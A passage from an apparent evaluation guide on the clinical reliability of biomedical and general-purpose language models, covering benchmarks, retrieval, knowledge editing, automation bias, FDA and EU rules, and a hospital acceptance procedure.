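|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 50.3% | 37.7% | 12.6 points |
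| PubMedQA | 74.4% | 66.1% | 8.3 points |
| BioASQ | 95.7% | 67.1% | 28.6 points |

MedQA is the only closed-book test of the three. After a correction for guessing, GPT-Neo's score was about 17 percent, half the 34 percent scored by BioMedLM, a model of the same size.

The gap on BioASQ is the largest but less informative. Two other biomedical models with about an eighth as many parameters scored 94.9 and 96.4 percent, so GPT-Neo's 67.1 percent is unusually low. On a yes-or-no test, such a score may mean that fine-tuning largely failed and GPT-Neo mostly gave the more common answer. The PubMedQA gap may also depend on fine-tuning, since Luo and colleagues got 75.0 percent on that test with the older and smaller GPT-2.

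GPT-Neo was also trained on biomedical papers, since its training collection, the Pile, includes the same PubMed text used to train BioMedLM, mixed with web pages, computer code and legal documents. Bolton and colleagues say that the whole Pile is eight times the size of its PubMed part, and that models like GPT-Neo train on 300 to 400 billion tokens. GPT-Neo therefore probably processed 40 to 50 billion tokens of PubMed text, compared with BioMedLM's 300 billion. The comparison supports training a small model only on biomedical text, with a biomedical vocabulary, but it doesn't establish that leaving out other text is an advantage in itself.

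### Larger general-purpose models

BioMedLM's advantage shrinks or disappears against much larger models. Its best MedQA score was 54.7 percent, slightly above the 53.6 percent for GPT-3.5, which Bolton and colleagues list at 175 billion parameters. GPT-4 scored 81.4 percent with only a few examples in the prompt.

That leaves open whether a large model would benefit from extra medical training. Bolton and colleagues suggested that it might, given how much PubMed text had helped at 2.7 billion parameters. Developers have since tried this many times, usually by training a finished general-purpose model further on medical text. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) compares the resulting models with the originals, and a companion paper, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), concludes that the extra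 training made only a limited difference.

A much larger comparison points the same way. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, tested 56 models in 12 languages on six sets of medical questions. They ran every combination of model, language and question set five times, which produced more than 32 million answers. Some of the medical models did better than their general-purpose counterparts and some did much worse:

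| Medical model | Change from its general-purpose counterpart |
|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | Up from 37.74% to 42.00% |
| MedGemma-27B | Up from 58.84% to 64.79% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 (8B, 70B and 72B) | Up, generally by less than 4 points |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, Bio-Medical-LLaMA-3-8B, MedReason-8B, OpenBioLLM-8B and 70B | Down, in some cases by more than 20% |

Some of the losses may have little to do with medicine, because the scores are averages over 12 languages, including Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu, and further training on English medical text may make a model worse at other languages. OpenBioLLM-8B may be an example. It did worse than Llama-3.1-8B here but slightly better, by 92 to 90 percent, on Khwaja and colleagues' English questions about drug classes.

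Size had a more consistent effect. Among the 44 models whose parameters are public, accuracy generally rose with the number of parameters, from about 15 percent for the worst model to 74.74 percent for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best overall score, 77.25 percent. GPT-5 scored 75.98 percent with its reasoning set to the minimum, so it could probably have done better. Yang and colleagues did not test BioGPT or BioMedLM.

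Specialisation helps small models much more than large ones. A likely reason is that large general-purpose models train on far more text, including much of the medical literature, and have enough parameters to retain more of it. Further training on the same papers adds little and can damage other abilities, such as following instructions.

Training on a narrower task can still help a small model. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model not much larger than BioMedLM, on medical questions in the 12 languages, and its average accuracy rose from 43.80 to 62.17 percent. The training questions came from the same collection of data sets as the test, so some of this gain probably came from training on the same format and languages. Still, anyone who needs a model of about BioMedLM's size would do better to start from a recent general-purpose one.

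### How well current systems do

The best-known recent result is in diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents a study, published in *Science* in October 2026, of MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates several AI agents to act like a panel of doctors. The agents question a simulated patient, order tests and discuss the diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

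The study is strong evidence that current systems can reason through a difficult case, but it doesn't measure the recall of single facts. A system that can ask for another test result may reach the right diagnosis despite gaps in what it remembers, though it could still ask the wrong questions even if it knew every fact. Сизов (2026) reports in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, a Ukrainian news report, that specialists, who usually handle such cases, did not take part in the comparison. The report also attributes much of the improvement to stronger underlying models. The best results came from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, both general-purpose models. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish outcomes for patients.

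In a *BMJ Open* study that appears to contradict this progress, researchers rated 49.6 percent of chatbots' answers to health questions as problematic. News outlets widely reported the figure in April 2026, but the answers date from February 2025. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the researchers asked five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Meta AI) 50 questions each, covering cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They counted an answer as problematic if a member of the public who followed it without professional advice could plausibly use an ineffective treatment or come to harm.

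The researchers wrote the questions to "strain" the chatbots toward misinformation. That is a legitimate way to look for weaknesses, but, as the researchers acknowledge, the 49.6 percent is not an error rate for ordinary questions. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* divides that figure into 30 percent somewhat problematic and 19.6 percent highly problematic, which comes to 75 and 49 answers out of 250.

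Of those 49 highly problematic answers, 40 were to open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list, and nine were to closed questions, which usually had one correct answer. A tester who used only closed questions would have missed most of the serious failures.

BMJ Group's press release says that 29 of Grok's 50 answers were highly problematic, but that figure needs checking before anyone repeats it. It would leave only 20 such answers among the other four chatbots' 200, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that quality did not differ significantly between the five. The 29 may also include answers rated somewhat problematic.

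Studies of newer chatbots are small and cover one condition each. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* examined 44 answers about a wrist injury. Eight, four from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash, contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, and none gave harmful advice. ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity made no such errors, but each gave only 11 answers, so the 95 percent Wilson interval for each chatbot's error rate extends up to 26 percent.

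Newer models still invent references, a fault that has outlasted some others. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, between 18.2 and 50.0 percent of ChatGPT-5.2's references were fabricated, as were between 10.0 and 58.3 percent of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70 percent of the questions. A newer model will usually recall more than BioMedLM does, but users still need a way to trace its answers to real sources.

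### Retrieval

Retrieval finds source documents or database entries and gives them to the model before it answers. Joy and Su (2025), in *Federated Knowledge Retrieval Elevates Large Language Model Performance on Biomedical Benchmarks*, built a system that uses drug and disease databases. For example, a user might ask which gene matters most in how the drug imatinib treats chronic myeloid leukaemia.

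1. **Identify the names.** The system picks out "imatinib" and "chronic myeloid leukaemia" and matches each to a standard identifier, so that a synonym leads to the same entry.
2. **Search.** It sends the identifiers to BioThings Explorer, a service that queries 61 biomedical databases, and asks for genes linked to the drug or to the disease.
3. **Turn the results into sentences.** A database link becomes a statement such as "imatinib inhibits ABL1".
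4. **Filter.** A second program can score how similar each sentence is to the question and drop the least similar ones.
5. **Answer.** The system puts the remaining sentences and the question into one prompt, and the language model writes the answer.

Joy and Su tested retrieval on 798 questions about genes, with answers from a curated database of how drugs work. Retrieval raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 51 to 75.8 percent and the larger GPT-4o's from 69.8 to 78.6 percent, so the smaller model with retrieval was more accurate than the larger one without it. At the time, GPT-4o mini cost $0.15 per million input tokens and GPT-4o cost $2.50, though retrieval makes each prompt longer.

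The averages don't show that retrieval also made some correct answers wrong. Joy and Su report how many wrong answers it corrected, and subtracting the net change in right answers from that number gives roughly how many right answers it made wrong.

| | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Right from memory | 407 | 557 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 245 | 119 |
| Right answers lost | about 47 | about 49 |
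| Right with retrieval | 605 | 627 |

GPT-4o lost about two right answers for every five that it gained. Let $A$ be a model's accuracy from memory, $g$ the share of its wrong answers that retrieval corrects, and $l$ the share of its right answers that retrieval spoils. Its accuracy with retrieval is then

$$A' = A(1-l) + (1-A)\,g,$$

which is higher than $A$ only if $A$ is below $g/(g+l)$. For GPT-4o, $g$ is about 49 percent and $l$ about 9 percent, so the break-even accuracy is about 85 percent. GPT-4o mini's figures give almost the same result. A model that already answered 90 percent of these questions correctly would do worse with this system, unless it were also better at ignoring unhelpful evidence. BioGPT and BioMedLM are far below that level on every test of recall described so far.

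Retrieval helped less with other kinds of question. Joy and Su asked 842 questions about which drug treats a disease by acting on a given biological process. GPT-4o's answers closely matched the expected drug 129 times from memory and 144 times (17 percent) with retrieval. These scores may be low partly because the answer key accepts only one drug where several could be correct. These questions also needed more evidence. Removing more than 40 percent of the retrieved sentences eliminated most of the benefit, whereas GPT-4o did no worse on the gene questions when the filter dropped the least relevant tenth.

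The test was easier than real use in one respect, because Joy and Su had labelled the drugs and diseases in advance. If a patient writes "water pill" or misspells a drug's name, the drug is harder to identify, and an error at that step sends the wrong evidence to the model.

Joy and Su did not test BioGPT or BioMedLM, and adding retrieval to either would take some work. GPT-4o can take in 128,000 tokens at once, enough for everything the search returned, while BioMedLM has to fit the evidence, question and answer into 1,024. A base model also isn't trained to answer questions from a supplied passage. BioMedLM's score of 95.7 percent on BioASQ suggests that it can learn to do so for yes-or-no questions, but the user would have to fine-tune it first and could put the same work into a newer model instead.

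Retrieval is a natural remedy for the errors found in BioGPT's writing. A system that supplied the current drug label would have included bicalutamide's approved use in the model's input, and the MedlinePlus page on hydroxychloroquine contains the warning missing from BioGPT's answer. Scores obtained with retrieval, like those of GeneTuring's database-connected models, do not measure recall.

### When the source is false

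A system that trusts its sources will repeat their errors. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, demonstrated this by inventing a disease called bixonimania, which supposedly causes sore eyes and discoloured eyelids after too much blue light from screens. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team began spreading information about it in early 2024 through two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers that haven't been peer reviewed.

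The bixonimania preprints were obvious fakes. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thank colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and one paper includes the sentence "This entire paper is made up." In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot nevertheless called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit.

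Some of these answers came from asking about bixonimania by name, a false-premise question like the one about hospital ghosts. More worryingly, others came from describing symptoms. Osmanovic Thunström says in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that the chatbots first suggested more likely causes, such as allergies and conjunctivitis, and mentioned bixonimania only after the user had ruled those out.

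The reports don't separate what the chatbots had learned in training from what they found by searching the web. Search seems to have played a part, at least for Copilot, because it belongs to a search engine and only a few months passed between the first posts and the answers. BioGPT can't have learned about bixonimania in training, because its training text ends in 2020, but it could repeat the claim a day after it was posted if it were connected to a web search.

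Restricting the system to better sources would have helped at first, because a curated database of diseases is much less likely than the open web to include a condition known only from two blog posts and two preprints. But Scientific American reports that a peer-reviewed paper later cited the fake work and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. After that, accepting only peer-reviewed papers would not have kept the condition out. Counting sources would not have helped either, because they all relied on the same made-up work. Curated databases also contain errors, and Joy and Su warn that uneven quality among the 61 they searched could put false links into the prompt.

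A tester can check for this weakness by adding a few invented entries, such as a made-up disease or a false approval, to a private copy of the sources. The tester can then measure how often the system repeats the false claims without comment, and whether it names the source so that a reader can look it up. The false entries should stay out of anything public.

### Editing single facts

Knowledge editing changes a trained model's output about one fact without retraining the whole model. Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, a widely used method, in 2022. It treats one layer of the model as a memory that maps the internal representation of a subject, the key $k$, to information about that subject, the value $v$. The layer's parameters form a table of numbers $W$, and multiplying $W$ by the key produces the value.

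1. **Find the layer.** The researcher uses a method much like the activation patching described earlier to see which layer matters most for recalling facts.
2. **Find the key.** The model processes the subject, for example "Evans syndrome", and the researcher records the key $k^*$ that reaches the layer.
3. **Find a new value.** A program searches for the value $v^*$ that would make the model give the desired answer.
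4. **Change the table** so that the key now leads to the new value, while disturbing other keys as little as possible:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v^* - W k^*)\,(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}k^*}$$

Here $C$ summarizes the keys that the layer normally receives. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k^*$ gives exactly $v^*$, so the edit works for that key. Other subjects' keys partly overlap with $k^*$, so their values shift too.

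Yi and colleagues applied ROME and four other methods to the facts in CliKT. They checked each edit with the unfinished sentence used to make it, such as "The causative agent of [disease] is", and with a paraphrase, such as "Which pathogen causes [disease]?" They also checked whether answers to unrelated questions stayed the same. These are the results for long-tail facts:

| Method | What it changes | Holds for original wording | Holds for paraphrases | Unrelated answers unchanged |
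|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | One layer | 98.02% | 68.42% | 83.70% |
| MEMIT | Several layers | 86.21% | 47.36% | 98.10% |
| MEND | Parameters, using a learned update rule | 91.32% | 46.75% | 89.60% |
| IKE | Nothing (it puts examples in the prompt) | 83.87% | 43.70% | 97.81% |
| Fine-tuning | One layer | 32.52% | 40.36% | 96.80% |

ROME's edits were the most likely to hold, but almost a third still failed when the wording changed. ROME also changed unrelated answers more often than the other methods did, altering about one in six. Someone who tested the edits only with their original sentences would conclude that nearly all of them had worked. Yi and colleagues don't state which model they measured, so these figures may not be exact for BioMedLM.

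For BioMedLM itself, they report that ROME improved accuracy on long-tail facts by about 52.08 percent, without saying whether this is a relative gain or a number of percentage points. Other figures in the study settle it. BioMedLM started at 38.2 percent, so a gain of 52.08 points would bring it to 90.3 percent. But Yi and colleagues also write that accuracy on long-tail facts after editing was still 16.15 percent lower, in relative terms, than on the most published facts. Accuracy on the most published facts would then have to be

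$$\frac{90.3}{1 - 0.1615} \approx 107.7 \text{ percent},$$

which is impossible. The gain must be relative, which puts BioMedLM at about $38.2 \times 1.52 \approx 58$ percent after editing. In other words, after the researchers had inserted the correct answers, BioMedLM still got about four in ten of the long-tail questions wrong. The questions used a different wording from the edits, so this fits the weak results for paraphrases.

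Facts with several correct answers are also difficult to edit. An edit that makes "rituximab" the most probable treatment for Evans syndrome makes the other two less probable, and CliKT's scoring can count that as a success. A doctor would want the model to still recall all three treatments, and testing this would require prompting it for a list after the edits.

Editing also requires someone to know which facts the model gets wrong. BioMedLM missed about 62 percent of CliKT's 22,952 long-tail facts, or more than 14,000. ROME makes one edit at a time, and although MEMIT can make many at once, fewer than half of its edits held when the prompt was paraphrased. Editing is therefore more useful for studying how models store facts than for repairing a medical model.

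### Choosing between the options

| Option | Cost | Privacy | Updating | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model run by a vendor | A fee for each token, no hardware | Patient data leaves the organisation | The vendor decides when, and may withdraw a version | Confident errors, invented references, secret training data |
| Open general-purpose model run locally | Hardware and staff | Data can stay inside | Install a newer model and test it again | The same kinds of error, and often lower accuracy in smaller versions |
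| Retrieval | A search system and longer prompts | Depends on where both the model and the databases run | Replace or correct the source | False, outdated or missing sources, and right answers lost |
| Knowledge editing | Little computing for each fact, much retesting | Data can stay inside | One known error at a time | Paraphrases, facts with several answers, side effects |

Privacy used to be a strong reason to choose BioMedLM, but open general-purpose models now offer the same protection. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, gpt-oss-120B came within 2.5 points of the best commercial model, and gpt-oss-20B scored 67.37 percent. Both need more powerful hardware than BioMedLM, but a user with only a laptop can use a recent general-purpose model of about 4 billion parameters.

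Retrieval can undo this protection if the search goes to an outside service. A query that combines a rare disease with an unusual drug may identify a patient even without a name. Keeping a local copy of the databases avoids this risk, but someone has to keep it up to date.

Retrieval adds little to the fees. If each of 1,000 questions comes with 2,000 tokens of evidence, the prompts grow by 2 million tokens. At the prices Joy and Su paid, that would add $0.30 with GPT-4o mini and $5.00 with GPT-4o. Checking and maintaining the sources will probably cost far more.

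For most people whose specialised model has failed, the best replacement is a recent general-purpose model that retrieves from a small set of maintained sources, such as national drug labels. A tester can ask it the same questions three times, first without a source, then with the correct source, and then with a deliberately false one. The first run measures recall, the second shows how many answers the source makes right or wrong, and the third shows how often the model repeats a falsehood because it was in the prompt.

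## Deciding whether a model can be used in patient care

A hospital can't decide from a test score alone whether to use a model, because an error rate that is acceptable in one job may be dangerous in another. A tool that sorts papers for a librarian can mislabel one in ten and still save work, but that error rate would be dangerous in a tool that tells patients which drugs they can combine. The table gives a verdict for each of four uses, based on the evidence.

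| Use | BioGPT or BioMedLM | A current general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting or extracting from supplied text | Possible after fine-tuning and a local test | Possible after a local test |
| Drafting for a clinician who checks | No | Possible where checking is quick |
| Answering a clinician's question from recall | No | No, unless it also supplies sources the clinician can open |
| Answering a patient | No | Only in a product tested for that purpose |

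### The evidence for each use

BioMedLM's best results come from tasks in which it is given text to work on. Bolton and colleagues cite a study in which it reached an F1 of 81.31 percent at finding biomedical names in text, the best result at the time. They also judge it better at biology than at clinical tasks, so a good score on research papers may not carry over to hospital notes.

Giving a model the source text doesn't prevent errors. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, models summarized reports on the removal of blood clots from stroke patients. Four of them had hallucination rates of 23 to 25 percent, and almost 45 percent of the hallucinations were about which side of the body the vessel was on. BioMistral-7B made errors despite its extra biomedical training.

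Drafting also depends partly on recall. For *What's Going On With Me*, GPT-4 turned hospital discharge letters into letters for patients. Of the 860 sentences it wrote, 31 (3.6 percent) were medically wrong, and 207 (24 percent) contained information that GPT-4 had added. A clinician who compares such a draft only with the original letter can't verify the additions. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 invented and omitted relevant details when summarizing 100 emergency visits, but the average error had little potential for harm. BioMedLM is a poor choice for this work because a long record won't fit into its 1,024-token context window.

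Neither model did well enough in the earlier tests to be used in patient care for questions it must answer from recall. BioMedLM got fewer than half of even the most widely published facts right, and BioGPT scored 60 percent on two-choice drug questions. Newer models recall more, but in at least one field they are still weaker at diagnosis and treatment than at other tasks. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* reviews 11 studies, in which models were rated highest for educating patients and extracting information and lowest for diagnosis and choosing treatments. Only two of the studies measured how often the models made things up, and none tracked the models' use in actual care.

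The high ratings for patient education don't make the models safe for that use. A clear, well-organized answer can still contain a false claim, and patients are the least able to notice one.

### The makers' limits and the licences

The makers' own limits already exclude much of patient care. Microsoft did not intend BioGPT for diagnosing consumers, and BioMedLM's model card limits text generation to research. Microsoft's Hoifung Poon also told Futurism that BioGPT could help find information in papers but was "not designed to weigh evidence", which rules it out for most questions about treatment.

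Bolton and colleagues are more optimistic, writing that BioMedLM could be part of an application that answers patients' questions, with additional safeguards to correct wrong numbers. Those safeguards would not be enough, because the worst faults in the model's published answers were omissions.

The licences are less restrictive than these statements. Microsoft released BioGPT under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use and disclaims any warranty. Other open licences are stricter. For example, the one BigScience wrote for its BLOOM model in 2022 forbids using the model to give medical advice. A hospital should therefore read the licence attached to the exact copy it downloads. A licence that permits clinical use doesn't show that the model is fit for it.

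It is reasonable to want a local model, because it is private and no vendor can change it without notice. Newer open models offer both benefits, so neither is a reason to choose BioGPT or BioMedLM.

### From single claims to whole answers

Suppose an answer contains five claims, each 95 percent likely to be right. If the errors are independent, the probability that the whole answer is right is

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77.$$

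If each claim had a 95 percent chance of being correct, independently of the others, almost one in four five-claim answers would contain an error. With ten claims, only 60 percent of answers would be entirely correct. For 95 percent of five-claim answers to be entirely correct, each claim would have to be 99 percent reliable.

A model's errors often aren't independent. If it mistakes one drug for another, it will probably get several claims about that drug wrong at once. This concentrates the errors in fewer answers, so more answers have none. If 95 percent of individual claims are right, between 75 and 95 percent of five-claim answers must be entirely right, however the errors are distributed.

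Real error rates can be lower, but clinical documents are also longer. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from notes that language models wrote. They found hallucinations in 1.47 percent of the sentences and judged 44 percent of the hallucinations serious enough to affect care. At that rate, again assuming that errors are independent, about 26 percent of 20-sentence notes would contain a hallucination and about 12 percent would contain a serious one.

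### Weighing errors by harm

A count of errors treats a wrong discovery date and a wrong contraindication as equal. To separate them, a tester can give each grade of harm a weight $w_g$, count the errors $n_g$ in each grade, and add up the products:

$$H = \sum_g w_g\, n_g$$

For the four grades used earlier to check passages, the weights might be 0 for no harm, 1 for minor harm, 10 for serious and 100 for grave. The table compares two invented models on 100 answers each.

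| | Wrong discovery dates (minor) | Wrong contraindications (grave) | Accuracy | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 0 | 90% | 10 |
| Model B | 0 | 2 | 98% | 200 |

Model B is more accurate but far more dangerous. The weight given to each type of error is a matter of judgement, so the tester should check whether the ranking depends on the weights. Here model B ranks worse as long as one wrong contraindication counts for more than five wrong dates, and few clinicians would dispute that it should.

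### When checking takes longer than writing

A clinician who checks every claim can catch errors, but the checking takes time. Let $T$ be the time needed to write the text without a model, $r$ the time to read the draft, $n$ the number of claims, $c$ the time to check one, $e$ the share that are wrong and $f$ the time to fix one. The model saves time only if

$$T > r + n(c + ef).$$

Suppose a reply takes six minutes to write and 40 seconds to read, each claim takes 45 seconds to check, 5 percent of claims are wrong, and each correction takes a minute. A draft with five claims then takes 280 seconds to read, check and correct, which saves 80 seconds. A draft with seven claims takes 376 seconds, longer than writing the reply from scratch. If each claim linked to the relevant passage and took only 15 seconds to check, a draft with 17 claims would still save time.

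A model's draft is easier to check when it is based on a record that the clinician already has open. When a model answers from recall, the clinician has to look up each claim to check it, which is most of the work they would have done anyway. A busy clinician may be tempted to skip the checks, which would save time but put the patient at risk. A safer compromise is to check every claim that could cause serious harm and a sample of the rest.

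*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies, published between 2023 and 2025, of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. In pilots with real patients, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all the ones they used. Many felt the drafts reduced their workload, but measured time savings were inconsistent.

### How well clinicians catch wrong advice

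Human review protects patients from a model's errors only if the reviewer notices them. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions, makes this less likely.

The most direct recent test is a randomized trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

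| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If the errors affected only the three with flawed advice, the raw drop in correct first diagnoses on those cases was about 29 points, twice the average. In practice, advice would usually be wrong less than half the time, but rarer errors could be harder to catch because clinicians would have more reason to trust the system. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't establish whether flawed advice is worse than none.

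The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were without help. Correct advice reportedly made an accurate decision ten times as likely, though this probably refers to odds, since a probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10 percent or less. The review also reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations from the AI don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

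Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

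If a share $e$ of drafts contains a serious error and the reviewer catches a share $d$ of those errors, then $e(1-d)$ of the drafts are still wrong after review. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts contain a serious error. If reviewers caught errors only as often as the very experienced radiologists resisted them, about 27 drafts would still be wrong after review. Catching an error in text is a different task from rating a mammogram, so a hospital should measure $d$ for its own staff and documents.

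Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion if they saw it before forming their own judgement. A hospital can reduce this effect by having clinicians record a provisional answer first, though the AI then saves less time.

In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, a classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of physicians whose patients had used the chatbot from those of physicians whose patients had not. This suggests that the physicians weren't copying the chatbot wholesale, but the comparison didn't test what they do when it is wrong.

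A model's accuracy is also a poor guide to how much it will help. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomized study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well alone.

### US rules

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its purpose is to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, but US law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions. The current guidance, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from January 29, 2026. It isn't binding, but it explains how the agency interprets the law. Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these conditions:

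1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
2. It works with medical information, such as patient records, clinical guidelines or drug labels.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a healthcare professional, without replacing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

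Software that makes recommendations to patients does not meet the third condition, so it counts as a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its device requirements for some low-risk products.

The fourth condition is the main obstacle for a model that answers from recall. At the FDA's March 2026 public briefing, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that software based on a large language model may meet this condition if clinicians can sufficiently review the basis for its recommendations. BioGPT and BioMedLM answer without a traceable source, so either would probably fail unless a hospital built a system around it that supplied one. The FDA also considers software for urgent decisions to fail this condition, because clinicians have too little time to review the basis for its recommendations.

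For example, the guidance exempts software that warns professionals about drug interactions on the basis of current drug labels or other up-to-date, peer-reviewed sources, if it also meets the fourth condition. The FDA recommends that such software link directly to a current source. A model that recalls interactions from papers published before 2021 does a similar job without that safeguard.

These rules may change. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it describes as neither draft nor final guidance. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, explains that the paper grades risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Telling users to talk to their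 doctor would not make an output less directive, so the referrals in BioMedLM's answers would count little in its favor. Sending everyone to the emergency department would also count as a failure.

### EU rules

In the European Union, software intended to inform decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally a medical device under the Medical Device Regulation. The regulation puts it in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do, and an independent body normally has to assess it before it goes on the market. Unlike US law, the regulation has no general exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can review.

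The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. These systems include AI-based medical devices that need an independent assessment. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act itself lists, such as the triage of emergency patients, and the later one to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Medical Device Regulation already applies, and the postponement doesn't suspend it.

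### Who is responsible for an adapted model

US provider groups want the FDA to hold developers rather than doctors responsible for the safety of generative AI devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). That argument works when a company sells a finished product, but it doesn't help a hospital that downloads BioGPT, fine-tunes it and connects it to patient records, because the hospital has then done the developer's work itself.

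The FDA's discussion paper, as quoted by Innolitics, similarly focuses on evaluating the final device as users receive it, "not the foundation model standing alone". Published scores for BioMedLM would therefore not be enough to evaluate a product built on it.

Under the EU's AI Act, someone who changes the purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The Act's exemption for systems made solely for research would not cover their use in treatment. The EU's Medical Device Regulation lets a hospital make devices for its own patients under lighter rules, but the hospital has to show that no equivalent product on the market meets those patients' needs, and it can't pass the device on to another organisation.

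Clinicians and hospitals still owe patients the ordinary duty of care, though its details differ between countries. Before adapting a model, a hospital should name the person who is responsible for the model's safety and has the authority to switch it off.

### An acceptance procedure

1. **Define the use.** State who will read the output, what they will do with it and which questions are out of scope. A model accepted for sorting papers has not been accepted for answering questions about them.
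2. **Build a local test set.** Use real documents or questions from the hospital, in the proportions in which they occur, with answers that experts have agreed on. Keep the set private so that it doesn't end up in a model's training data.
3. **Set thresholds by harm before seeing any results.** A hospital might accept minor errors in 5 percent of outputs, serious errors in 1 percent, and no grave errors in 300 test items. Even a perfect result on 300 items leaves a true rate of up to about 1 percent possible, so a use with the potential for grave harm needs a larger test or a second safeguard.
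4. **Set an abstention rule.** Choose a confidence level below which the system must decline to answer, and confirm it on separate questions. Suppose a model gets 240 of 400 questions right. With a strict cut-off, it might answer only 100 and get 96 right. Errors would fall from 160 to 4, but staff would have to answer the other 300 questions themselves.
5. **Check dates.** Include questions whose answers changed after the model's training text ended, such as revised drug labels. A model's confidence gives no warning that an answer is out of date, so such questions should go to a current source.
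6. **Run the system without letting it affect care.** The FDA's discussion paper calls this shadow deployment: the system processes real cases, but clinicians treating the patients don't see the output. Reviewers can then compare it with what the clinicians did. In a separate exercise, give staff drafts with planted errors and count how many they catch.
7. **Keep an incident log.** For each error, record the prompt, the output, the model version, any sources supplied, the grade of harm, and whether someone caught the error before it reached a patient. Include near misses, and decide in advance which incidents will stop the system.
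8. **Retest after each change.** A new model version, prompt, source database or round of fine-tuning can introduce errors that the first test did not find, and so can a new group of patients. Run the full test set again, including the items that the old version got right. Even if nothing in the system changes, repeat the date check on a fixed schedule, because medical knowledge will have moved on.
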